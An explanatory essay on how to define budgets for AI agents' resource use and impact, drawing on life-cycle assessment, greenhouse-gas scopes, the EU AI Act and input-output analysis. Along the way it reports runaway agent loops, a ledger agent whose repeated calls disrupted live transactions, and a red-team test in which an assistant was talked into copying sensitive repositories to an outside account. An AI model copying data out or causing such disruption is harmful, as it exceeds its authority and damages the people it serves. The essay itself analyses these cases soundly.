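# Drawing accounting boundaries around an AI system's resource use and impact

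## What a budget for an AI agent has to count

A budget for an AI agent limits what the agent may use up, or how much it may change its surroundings, while it carries out a task. Setting a budget requires a rule for which resource use and which changes count as the agent's own. That rule is easy to state for one model answering one question, but harder when the agent passes work to other agents, shares equipment with them, or changes things that people then react to. Environmental accountants have struggled with much the same problem for decades in life-cycle assessment (LCA), the standard method for adding up the environmental burdens of a product or service over its whole life.

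An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, for example to search the web or add a row to a database, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next step. This exchange is a tool call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the software cuts it off.

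Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average a little less than an English word, and providers charge by the token. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, a walk-through of such a loop by the programmer Anhaia, uses prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. At those rates, a call that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 4.5 cents. Anhaia's sample code sends the whole conversation so far with every call, so later steps cost more than earlier ones.

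An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, another agent with its own conversation and tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes an arrangement in which an orchestrator coordinates subagents through one protocol and the subagents call tools through another. All these conversations cost money. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research system uses roughly 15 times as many tokens as a single chat.

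Much of the demand for spending caps comes from people who have already received large bills. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, wasted that sum in one weekend. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project with Claude and that nobody noticed for nearly five months.

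### The $47,000 loop

In one much-retold case, a team had four agents researching market data, and two of them got stuck in a loop. One kept asking for help, the other kept asking for clarification, and nothing in the system marked the conversation as finished. Because every message looked like legitimate work, the loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000.

The versions of this story seem to come from a single account. Anhaia traces it to a Medium post, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the case and cites the Tech Startups article, crediting it to Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the system to GetOnStack, a company that was promoting a platform to prevent this kind of loss.

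The weekly costs ZenML gives also fall short of the $47,000 total. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. Data Party THU's summary of the original post, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, says the total reached $47,000 "before we shut it down", so the missing amount, about $21,000, may belong to a fifth week. But ZenML puts the whole amount within four weeks. Neither ZenML nor Anhaia nor Ye and Tan provide an invoice or a log, so the only evidence for the figure is an interested party's own account.

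There is much better evidence for the mechanism than for the amount. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems built on seven frameworks. According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), needless repetition of steps was the most common failure, at 15.7 percent, and failure to recognise when to stop accounted for another 12.4 percent. Those systems are old by now and the rates have probably changed, but common failures like these are enough to explain a loop of this sort.

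### Resource budgets and impact budgets

A resource budget caps what an agent may consume, such as tokens, money, time, energy or tool calls. All of these are flows, quantities that somebody can meter. Ye and Tan give each resource *i* a limit *b*ᵢ and require that its running consumption *c*ᵢ(*t*) satisfy *c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ. Their example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, ten iterations and $5 of external cost. Using up any one of them ends the run, so the budget doesn't require converting one resource into another, such as web searches into tokens.

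Caps like these can greatly reduce token use. Ye and Tan ran a pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, twice on each of 70 programming problems. One run had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and prompts that showed the model how much of the budget remained. The other had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use was 34,606 tokens without the budget and 3,461 with it. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token cap can't have stopped any of the budgeted runs, because their standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens is too small for even one to have reached 50,000. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds and from the prompts.

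An impact budget caps how much an agent may change the world. A single failure can cause both overspending and unwanted impact. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays an example from a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company had an agent reconciling its ledger, with permission to write to its billing databases. When a corrupted entry made a formatting tool fail, the agent kept trying to repair it, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. A spending cap would have ended the loop sooner and might well have limited both the cost and the disruption.

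In other cases a spending cap is useless. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code repositories to an outside account that the testers controlled. Copying them takes only a few tool calls, which any token budget large enough for the assistant's ordinary work would have allowed.

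Capping impact therefore takes an extra step. After counting the changes an agent caused, somebody has to decide how much each one matters, such as how many deleted test files equal one delayed payment or one leaked repository. Meters don't provide these weights, so all the measures that researchers have proposed for an agent's impact need another source for them. Most of these measures compare what happened with some baseline course of events.

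### How life-cycle assessment divides the work

Life cycle assessment (LCA) keeps counting and judging in separate stages. Suh (2004), in *Materials and energy flows in industry and ecosystem networks*, defines it as a tool to quantify a product's environmental impacts from raw material extraction through manufacturing and use to disposal. The international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 specify how to do it. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers should adopt the method, and describe its four stages: goal and scope, inventory, impact assessment and interpretation.

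This example uses a kitchen radio and invented quantities. Suh mentions an hour of listening to the radio as one of the less usual flows in LCA models.

In the goal and scope stage, the analyst states the study's purpose and sets the functional unit and the system boundary. The functional unit is the quantified service to which the analyst relates all burdens, in this case one hour of listening. Counting by the hour lets the analyst compare a cheap radio that breaks after two years with a solid one that lasts twenty, or either of them with a phone. The system boundary determines which processes and effects count. It clearly includes making, powering and scrapping the radio, but whether it should include the broadcaster's transmitter is debatable.

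The inventory lists the flows that cross the boundary. Suppose making and scrapping the radio emits 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide and the radio plays for 10,000 hours, which comes to 2 grams per hour. The radio draws 5 watts, which adds another 2 grams per hour on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The transmitter draws 10 kilowatts and has 2,000 listeners, so each listener's share is also 5 watts, or 2 grams per hour. An hour of listening therefore emits 4 grams if the boundary excludes the transmitter and 6 grams if it includes it. If the transmitter belongs in the true total, leaving it out produces a truncation error of 2 grams. LCA uses the term allocation for dividing the transmitter's emissions among its listeners.

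Impact assessment turns the list into quantities of harm. A real inventory for a radio would also contain methane, solvents, metals and many other substances. The analyst multiplies each flow by a characterisation factor, the weight that converts it into a quantity of impact, and adds up the products. For global warming, a gram of methane counts as somewhat under 30 grams of carbon dioxide over a century and about 80 over twenty years. Analysts can't determine by measurement which period to use. In LCA, experts make such choices once and publish them, so that everyone can apply the same weights. Fernandez and colleagues point to TRACI, a set of factors from the US Environmental Protection Agency. No comparable table is in general use for deleted files or delayed payments.

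In the interpretation stage, the analyst looks for the parts that contribute most to the result and checks how much the result depends on the assumptions. For this radio, it depends heavily on the number of listeners. With 200 listeners instead of 2,000, the transmitter's share rises to 20 grams an hour and far exceeds everything else.

The 6 grams are an attributional figure. Attributional accounting assigns a product or agent its share of existing burdens, while consequential accounting estimates how a decision changes total burdens. The consequential figure is different for somebody who already owns the radio and is deciding whether to leave it on for another hour. The transmitter runs anyway, so only the radio's 5 watts change. If a gas-fired plant emitting 500 grams per kilowatt-hour supplies them, the extra hour adds 2.5 grams. Neither figure is a mistake. Only the attributional figure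 adds up to the system's total emissions when summed over all hours and listeners, but the consequential figure is the better guide to whether to switch the radio off. The same choice between methods arises for an agent on a server that its owner has already rented.

Fernandez and colleagues do a similar calculation for a language model, with a batch of processed requests as the functional unit. They add the impact of running the requests, a share of the impact of manufacturing the hardware (in proportion to how much of the hardware's life the requests use), and the impact of experiments and training divided by all the inferences the model will ever perform. Nobody knows the total number of inferences until the model is retired. An analyst can estimate it and revise the study later, but a budget that is supposed to halt an agent while it is running has to use the estimate.

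### A test for a well-defined budget

How much of LCA carries over depends on what one demands of a budget. The working test applied throughout this reference is its own and comes from neither the ISO standards nor the literature on agents. A budget is well-defined if it meets four conditions:

1. Two accountants with the same records reach the same figure.
2. The figure does not change when the same work is described differently, for example as two agents instead of one.
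3. Someone can compute the figure in time to stop an action.
4. Nobody can meet the budget by moving the burden out of view.

Accountants easily disagree when the boundary is loosely defined. Published estimates of language models' water use differ by orders of magnitude, and Fernandez and colleagues attribute part of the spread to whether the estimate includes off-site water, such as the water power stations use to generate a data centre's electricity. Token counts are easier to agree on, as long as everyone uses the same provider's count.

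Anhaia's remedy for the $47,000 loop can fail when the work is split between agents. The sample code gives an agent a limit of ten steps, a budget of $1 and a detector for repeated tool calls, but it creates all three afresh each time an agent starts. If two agents consult each other through tools that start the other agent with this code, every message brings a new $1 budget, a new step count and an empty detector. The agents could go back and forth without triggering any of the guards, while a single agent doing the same work in one conversation would trigger them almost at once. Ye and Tan avoid this by requiring all the agents' combined consumption to stay within one total.

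Even when a budget counts tokens, a monitor can block the next call but not the one in progress. Ye and Tan point out that the software learns how many tokens a call used only after the call returns. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Limiting the length of each reply reduces the overshoot. Some budgets don't stop spending at all. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant whose account also had a spending cap of $1,400. An outside attacker ran up the bill overnight using a forgotten access key, but a runaway agent could have done the same.

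An accounting boundary can leave out resource use without anyone intending to hide it. Fernandez and colleagues note that reasoning models do more computation when they answer, and so reach a performance that would otherwise take additional training. Someone who measures only training will record a saving and miss the added computation. Similarly, an agent with a tight token budget can call a paid service that runs its own model, so that another company records the tokens. The agent can also stop early and leave a person to finish the job, in hours that nobody records. Life cycle assessment (LCA) addresses this by drawing a wide boundary, but that brings in estimates that accountants can dispute, and collecting the data may take longer than the agent's task.

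## Stating the purpose, the unit and the system boundary

Before collecting data, a life-cycle analyst writes down the study's purpose, functional unit and system boundary. An agent's budget needs the same statement, because a two-dollar cap could cover only the agent's own model calls, or it could also cover the search service the agent pays for and the engineer who checks the result.

The rules for this statement come from ISO 14040, which sets out the LCA framework, and ISO 14044, which contains the detailed requirements. Both date from 2006. ISO (2006) lists the first edition of ISO 14044 as current, with amendments in 2017 and 2020 and confirmation in 2022. ISO (2026), a standard for environmental product declarations issued in June 2026, still builds on both. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *FDBNS ISO 14044* (2025), a draft national standard, reproduces the 2006 text.

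### Who will use the figure

Under ISO 14044, the analyst must state the study's intended application, the reasons for doing it, its audience, and whether the results are meant to support public claims that one product is better than another. Such claims bring extra requirements, including a review by interested parties.

For agents, too, the purpose determines which figure is useful. Software that halts a run needs a figure it can read within seconds, such as tokens used or money spent. A manager choosing between two agents can wait a month, but needs a figure that includes the hours people spend correcting each agent's mistakes. A company reporting its emissions needs kilograms of carbon dioxide, which it has to estimate because nobody meters them task by task.

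Some of the standard fits budgets badly. Its opening clause excludes contractual and regulatory purposes from its intended use, and a budget works more like a contract than a study. A poor boundary in a study gives readers a misleading figure, while in a budget it makes the software halt useful work or let spending continue.

ISO 14044 also allows the analyst to revise the scope when the data are unexpected, and the analyst should document the change. An agent's owner can't do this in the middle of a run, because widening the boundary could put the agent over its limit for things it had already done, and narrowing it could make the limit ineffective. The owner has to revise the boundary between runs. They can log everything over a few dozen trial tasks, see where the resources went, then set the boundary and keep it unchanged.

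### Per what unit

ISO 14044 requires a clearly defined, measurable functional unit, and comparisons between systems must be based on the same function. The analyst then works out the reference flow, which is the amount of output a system needs to deliver one functional unit. For an agent that repairs software, the functional unit might be one bug fixed with all the project's tests passing, and the reference flow would be the number of attempts this takes.

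Suppose one agent uses 40,000 tokens per attempt to fix a bug and succeeds half the time, while another uses 60,000 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each agent retries until it succeeds, the first uses an average of 80,000 tokens per fixed bug and the second about 67,000.

Most caps on agents have no functional unit. A limit of 100,000 tokens per run restricts a flow, regardless of what the run achieves. The limit is enough to stop a runaway loop, but it doesn't show whether the agent was wasteful or even finished the job.

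The choice of unit can change an AI figure more than anything else. Bahi (2026) derives reference values for 19 kinds of task in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of the electricity that AI models use when they run. A short chat answer takes 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), an answer from a model that reasons at length 4.7 Wh, one task delegated to a coding agent 150 Wh, and a developer's full day with coding agents 2,150 Wh. "One use of AI" could mean any of these, and the largest is more than 6,000 times the smallest.

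The values for agents are also the least certain. They come from two people's analyses of logs from their own coding agents, and the value for a single delegated task, 60 to 290 Wh, is based on only one of those analyses. Two estimates for a whole coding session, 41 and 600 Wh, differ by a factor of about 15. Much of the uncertainty concerns cached text, the earlier conversation that a provider stores in partly processed form so that the model can re-read it with less computation at each step. No provider discloses how much energy this re-reading takes. One of the analyses tries values from 1 to 25 percent of the energy of reading new text.

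### Which processes may stay outside

Under ISO 14044, the analyst should ideally trace every input back to material or energy taken directly from nature, and every output forward to what the system releases into nature. Because suppliers also buy from other suppliers, following this rule strictly would mean analyzing most of the world economy. For example, a radio factory buys from a chip factory, which buys from a chemical plant, which may well buy radios.

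Practitioners leave out minor processes under a cut-off rule, and ISO 14044 describes three criteria for deciding what to include. Under the mass criterion, the analyst includes the inputs that together make up more than a set percentage of the total weight of inputs to the product. The energy criterion works the same way with energy inputs. The environmental significance criterion adds inputs that are light and need little energy but matter for another reason, such as toxicity. The standard leaves the percentages to the analyst.

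It also warns against relying on mass alone. Suppose the kitchen radio weighs a kilogram, with 970 grams in the plastic case and the speaker and 30 in the circuit board. The case and the speaker are enough to meet a 95 percent mass rule, so the circuit board is left out, although making its chips may well take more energy than making all the rest.

Whichever criterion the analyst uses, ISO 14044 permits an omission only if it does not significantly change the study's overall conclusions. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues point out in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* (2004) that this condition is circular. To show that a process is negligible, the analyst has to know its size, which means collecting the data that the cut-off was supposed to make unnecessary. In practice, analysts have never assessed many of the processes they leave out.

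The paper, which Suh reprints in the thesis, adds three objections to the criteria themselves. Neither theory nor experience guarantees that an input with little mass or energy has little impact. Some inputs, such as services, can't be judged by mass or energy at all. And many trivial omissions can add up to a large one. According to the abstract, the processes left out sometimes contribute as much as those included.

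Suh and co-authors were criticising ISO 14041, which ISO 14044 replaced two years later. ISO 14044 kept all three criteria and the same condition. It does require a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the data and assumptions to see what matters and then redraws the boundary. This helps with processes for which the analyst has at least a rough figure, but it can't reveal the importance of a process that nobody thought to include in the model.

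For an agent's own calls, the circularity mostly disappears. Every model call and tool call passes through software that can record it with almost no overhead, so the owner can measure everything first and needs no cut-off. A cut-off would also be risky, because small omissions add up here too. A rule that ignored tool calls costing less than a cent could miss nearly $150 in a run of 15,000 calls, about as many as the ledger-repairing agent in Churchill's account made within an hour.

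The same problem arises wherever the owner's software can't measure resource use. When an agent buys a market report, it can record the price, but not how many tokens another company's model used to write the report. For such gaps, ISO 14044 requires the analyst to document how the study treats missing data, and recommends entering an explained non-zero value, an explained zero, or a value calculated from similar processes. Budget software that has no meter for a tool usually fails to do this without anyone noticing, because it adds nothing to the total and doesn't explain why.

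Mass and energy don't indicate an action's impact. For example, one short command can delete a customer database. The nearest equivalent of the environmental-significance criterion would be a list of actions that always count, however few resources they use.

### Boundaries drawn by control: Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions draw the boundary another way. They follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which sorts emissions by the company's relation to the source instead of by size. Swiss Life's *Greenhouse gas emissions* defines Scope 1 as direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 as emissions from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 as all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from suppliers to customers. According to the GHG Protocol, Scope 3 can be the largest source of emissions.

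The GHG Protocol plans to replace its separate standards for the scopes with one standard published jointly with ISO (*Consolidated Standard Development Plan*, 2026). It expects to consult the public in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the standard in the fourth quarter of 2028.

By analogy, an agent's Scope 1 would be its own computing, its Scope 2 the electricity behind that computing, and its Scope 3 everything else it buys, including paid tools, other companies' agents, and a share of the hardware and the model's training. The analogy is useful as a checklist but loose. A processor emits no carbon dioxide where it runs, so real greenhouse accounts list its operation under electricity. An agent also owns nothing, so somebody has to decide whose accounts it belongs to.

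That decision changes every label. For a company that rents a model over the internet, *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) places purchased inference (running a trained model for a customer) in Scope 3 Category 1, purchased goods and services. The table shows how each party would report the same burdens.

| Burden | Provider that runs the model | Company that rents it | Analogue for an agent |
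|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the data centre's backup generators | Scope 1 | Scope 3 | Own computing |
| Electricity for processors and cooling | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Electricity |
| Manufacture of chips and servers | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | Bought |
| A web search the agent pays another firm for | None | Scope 3 | Bought |

The same kilowatt-hour appears in the provider's Scope 2 and in the customer's Scope 3. Llopis-Garcia explains that value-chain accounting intends this overlap, because it gives both parties a reason to reduce the burden. As a result, companies' totals can't be added together without double counting. A budget for several agents, however, needs counts that can be added. If a parent agent counts its subagent's tokens and the subagent counts them too, the sum will be too high, and a task may be stopped with plenty of its budget left.

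A boundary based on control also makes it easy to shift a burden outside the accounts. A company that sells its delivery vans and hires a courier lowers its Scope 1 emissions without reducing the exhaust from its deliveries. Similarly, an agent can use fewer of its own tokens by calling a paid service. Under the GHG Protocol, the courier's emissions count in the company's Scope 3, though usually as an estimate.

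### One prompt from Google, one response from Mistral

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, give a clear numerical example of how the choice of boundary affects a measurement. They measured the electricity Google used in May 2025 to answer text prompts to Gemini, its AI assistant. They recorded the power and running time of each machine that served Gemini, added up the energy used over at least a day, and divided the total by the number of prompts in that period. They did this with a narrow boundary, similar to those in earlier studies, and with a comprehensive one.

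| Component, in Wh per median prompt | Narrow | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | left out | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The comprehensive figure is 2.4 times the narrow one, but the wider boundary accounts for only part of the gap. The energy figure for the chips alone rises from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.4, because the narrow figure uses only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a laboratory benchmark. Widening the boundary from the chips to the whole facility accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

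Even the comprehensive boundary leaves out model training, data storage, the user's device and the network outside Google. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the device and the outside network because Google does not control them, the same reasoning that underlies the scopes. They also apply a cut-off to exclude traffic inside the data centre, which they estimate to be negligible.

Their unit is odd in two ways. They name "one serving AI computer" as the functional unit, although a computer is equipment and the service is the answered prompt. They also derive the "median prompt" from model averages instead of individually measured prompts. They calculated an average for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for whichever model served the middle prompt in the ranking. Using a median keeps rare, very long prompts from distorting the result, which makes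 sense for describing a typical user. But it is a poor basis for setting a budget, because a budget exists to catch those rare, very long runs.

Converting energy use into carbon emissions requires another choice, between market-based and location-based accounting. Google's figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt is market-based, which credits the company for the clean energy it buys. On that basis, its electricity was counted at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. A location-based figure uses the actual mix of the local grids, which gives 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Of the 0.03 grams, about 0.023 comes from electricity and 0.010 mainly from making the hardware. With the location-based factor, the electricity part rises to 0.083 grams and the total to about 0.09, three times the published figure.

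This choice also affects what a cut-off would remove. The hardware part is about 30 percent of the market-based total and 11 percent of the location-based one, so a 15 percent cut-off would keep it in the market-based total but drop it from the location-based one.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle assessment of the company's Large 2 model. Two outside consultancies reviewed the assessment, which gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token response. These figures are about 38 times Google's carbon figure and 170 times its water figure of 0.26 millilitres.

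Part of the difference comes from the accounting methods rather than the machines. Mistral uses location-based emissions for electricity, and adjusting for this alone reduces the carbon ratio from 38 to about 12. Google counts only the water that its data centres consume in cooling. The rest of the difference could come from the size of the model, the length of the answers, how busy the machines were, or the local grid. Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes, because Mistral gives no energy figure and Google gives no token count.

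The wording of Mistral's other headline figure leaves its boundary unclear. The company gives 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent as the footprint of training Large 2, but the same sentence describes this as what the model had generated "after 18 months of usage". A reader can't tell whether the figure includes emissions from answering users during those 18 months. This matters because 20,400 tonnes equals the emissions of about 18 billion responses at 1.14 grams each. Mistral also had to approximate the impact of making the chips, because no reliable life-cycle inventory of them existed. The study complied with ISO 14040 and 14044, so compliance evidently doesn't ensure that a short public summary makes the boundary clear.

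### How much of the disagreement boundaries explain

Bahi built the TokWatt database around the idea that published figures disagree most often because studies count different things and use different units of work. The database contains 134 estimates from 13 sources. Each estimate has flags for five components: the chips, the rest of the server, idle capacity, facility overhead and the manufacture of the hardware.

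The flags confirm that estimates differ in what they count. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 count the chips and 112 count the rest of the server, but only one fully counts idle capacity and none counts manufacturing. Five state no boundary, including the figure of 0.34 Wh per query that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in June 2025.

To make the estimates comparable, Bahi converts them to a common boundary of server plus facility overhead. He multiplies estimates that count only chips by 1.72, the ratio from Google's measurement, and those that count the server but not the overhead by 1.13. As a test, multiplying Google's own narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of its broader figure of 0.24 Wh, because the factor corrects for the boundary but not for the choice of unusually efficient data centres.

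The boundary matters less in the results than the idea behind the database suggests. After conversion, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. Conversion changed only 22 of the 132 values. When Bahi skipped conversion, five of seven reference values stayed the same.

The range narrows when similar systems are compared. Five estimates for the standard model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial system, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. The extremes in the full set come from a small open model and a 2023 estimate based on early assumptions. The close agreement calls for some caution because one of the five is Altman's figure, whose boundary is unknown, and three are calculated from assumed hardware and usage. For operating energy, the boundary therefore changes a figure by a factor of about two, while the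 task and the model change it by factors of hundreds or thousands. Boundaries could matter more for burdens that TokWatt leaves out, such as training.

An agent's owner should put most of the effort into specifying the task and the model, because an average over mixed tasks is of very little use for predicting the next one.

### Four tiers for purchased inference

Most companies that use agents rent the model, and have only a bill to work from. Llopis-Garcia's method, first published in June 2026, starts from whatever the bill contains and assigns each AI service to one of four tiers:

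- Tier 1 uses money spent, multiplied by average emissions per euro in the supplier's industry.
- Tier 2b uses the number of messages or user accounts, which default values convert into tokens.
- Tier 2a uses exact token counts for each model.
- Tier 3 uses the supplier's own emissions figure for that customer. No major provider offers one yet, so this tier is empty.

The boundary is cradle-to-gate, which means it covers everything up to the point where the customer receives the service. It includes electricity, hardware manufacturing, data centre construction, and a share of the final training runs. Other development work goes on a separate line because its size is estimated from industry-wide ratios.

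Tier 1 illustrates the problems with a crude unit. Its estimate is 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate for the same purchase. It also can't reflect a switch to a smaller model or a cleaner grid, although by Llopis-Garcia's figures emissions differ twelvefold between model classes and ninefold between regions.

Even exact token counts need weights, since writing a token takes more energy than reading one. Llopis-Garcia converts billed tokens into effective tokens:

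*T*ₑ = (*T*ₒᵤₜ + 0.30 × *T*ₙₑᵥᵥ + 0.05 × *T*cached) / 1.339

Here *T*ₒᵤₜ is the number of tokens the model writes, *T*ₙₑᵥᵥ the number it reads for the first time, and *T*cached the number it re-reads from the cache. The formula divides by 1.339 because the energy measurements behind the method already include some reading. An agent step that reads 10,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 comes to 4,000 / 1.339, or about 2,990 effective tokens. If 9,000 of the tokens it reads are in the cache, the result is 1,750 / 1.339, or about 1,310. A plain token cap would count 11,000 tokens in both cases, although the second uses less than half the energy of the first.

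Llopis-Garcia includes an element if it amounts to at least 1 percent of the emissions from serving a mid-sized model on an average grid. Hardware, at 2.8 percent, and construction, at 1.3 percent, are inside the boundary. The largest excluded element with a known bound, the external network, is at most 0.43 percent. Llopis-Garcia set the threshold after estimating these sizes, at a level that separates the larger elements from the smaller ones, and construction would fall below it at the low end of its estimated range. Provider staff and offices are excluded without any estimate. This is the circularity that Suh and co-authors described, and Llopis-Garcia handles it about as honestly as possible, by measuring what can be measured, naming the rest and disclosing how the threshold was chosen.

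Two accountants who apply the method to the same bill with the same version of the dataset should get the same number, such as 2.1 tonnes a year for fifty developers using coding agents on a mid-sized model, or 8.3 tonnes on a top model. Llopis-Garcia claims only that the figure is traceable, not that it is accurate, because nobody has tested the method against metered energy. Published estimates of energy per query that could describe a mid-sized model are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high as the method's value.

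A single agent task can fall into several tiers. The agent's model calls belong in Tier 2a, while a paid research tool that runs its own model belongs in Tier 1, because the agent's owner sees only the price. If the agent moves work from its own model to the tool, its estimated emissions could rise severalfold even if its actual emissions stay the same.

### A boundary written into law

Legislators also have to define which computation counts. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the Act's recitals, the total covers work meant to make the model more capable before its release, including the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data. The total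 excludes computation after release, when the model answers users or works as an agent.

That boundary fits its purpose fairly well, because the Act uses training computation as an early sign of what a model can do, and regulators need that sign before release. It would be useless for an agent's budget, since everything an agent consumes falls outside it. It also misses computation that developers shift from training to answering, a weakness that Fernandez and colleagues noted in accounts that cover only training.

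The Act is less clear about the boundary of another duty. Providers of general-purpose models must document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Llopis-Garcia reads this as mainly about training and development, because it comes directly after the item on training computation. But the wording doesn't limit it to those stages, and elsewhere the Act mentions training explicitly where a provision covers training alone. Under either reading, a company can't use the documentation to fill in the energy part of an agent's budget, because it goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and customers have no right to see it.

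### A boundary statement for one agent

For the bug-fixing agent, a usable statement could be short. The purpose of the figure is to halt the run when money runs out. The unit is one bug fixed with all tests passing. The account includes every model call by the agent and its subagents, and every charge from a paid tool. It doesn't list hardware and training separately, because the provider's prices already have to cover them, and it leaves out the engineer's time for checking the repair, because no meter records it. This statement would meet ISO 14044, which calls for enough detail to let another practitioner duplicate the inventory.

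Different accountants could reproduce a result exactly even if its boundary were badly chosen. Suppose one agent costs $2 per bug and an engineer needs ten minutes to check its work, while another costs $1 and needs thirty minutes of checking. At $60 an hour for the engineer's time, the totals are $12 and $31 per bug. The second agent is cheaper if the account covers only the provider's bill, but more expensive if it also includes the engineer's time.

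The standard's requirement that the boundary fit the goal helps here, because the narrow boundary suits a study meant to cap the provider's bill but not one meant to choose between the agents. But the person who draws the boundary also writes the goal, so someone who prefers the second agent can describe the study as one of provider costs. For public comparisons of products, ISO 14044 requires a review by interested parties, which guards against this. An agent's owner can do something similar with little effort by asking the people who bear the omitted burdens, in this case the engineers, to agree to the boundary before the first run.

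## Estimating what the boundary leaves out

An analyst can add an engineer's checking time to an account once someone points it out, but supply chains are harder to account for completely. The part of the true total that an account misses is called its truncation error. Practitioners of life cycle assessment (LCA) estimate this error with input-output analysis, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed to trace what industries buy from one another.

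### Adding up a supply chain

Suppose a customer orders a list of products, *y*. A table *A* holds the recipe for each product: the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of product *i* that goes into one unit of product *j*. Filling the order takes *y* itself, plus the inputs *Ay*, plus the inputs to those inputs, *A*²*y*, and so on up the chain. Total production *x* is therefore

*x* = *y* + *Ay* + *A*²*y* + *A*³*y* + …

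Nobody has to add up the tiers one by one. Everything produced for the order goes either to the customer or into making something else, so *x* = *y* + *Ax*. Rearranging gives (*I* − *A*)*x* = *y*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*

To get emissions, the analyst multiplies each quantity in *x* by the emissions from making one unit and adds up the results.

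The series has a finite sum only if the tiers eventually shrink. The ratio of each tier to the one before it approaches the dominant eigenvalue of *A*, so the series converges when this eigenvalue is below 1. It normally is in a table of money flows, because a firm spends less than a dollar on inputs for each dollar of goods it sells, and the rest goes to wages, taxes and profit.

With a single product, *A* is an ordinary number. If each unit of output needs 0.4 units of input, the total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. An analyst who counts only the unit itself misses 40 percent of the total. Adding the direct suppliers brings the count to 1.4, which still misses 16 percent.

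Industries that buy from each other cause no difficulty. Suppose making a dollar's worth of radios takes 30 cents' worth of chips, and making a dollar's worth of chips takes 20 cents' worth of radios. An order for one dollar of radios then requires $1.06 of radios and 32 cents of chips in total, including every round of purchases between the two industries.

### Filling the gaps with economy-wide tables

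National statistical offices publish the tables this calculation needs. They cover the whole economy, but coarsely. Hagenaars, Heijungs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid LCA for sustainable transitions* that even the US table with 405 sectors, one of the most detailed, puts wind turbines in the same sector as steam and gas turbines. Ordinary LCA describes particular processes in detail but leaves many out. Hybrid assessment uses process data where the analyst has them and fills the gaps from the tables. Suh and colleagues recommended it as a way to satisfy the ISO rules on cut-offs, since it gives the analyst at least a rough estimate of whatever the process data omit.

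Hagenaars and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a battery factory. The analyst may know that a kilogram of batteries takes 0.1 kilograms of polypropylene but have no data on how polypropylene is made. The analyst then multiplies that quantity by the price per kilogram and by the basic plastics sector's total emissions per dollar. The analyst may also have overlooked other inputs entirely, such as research and development, and estimates those by assuming that the factory spends its money like the average maker of electrical equipment.

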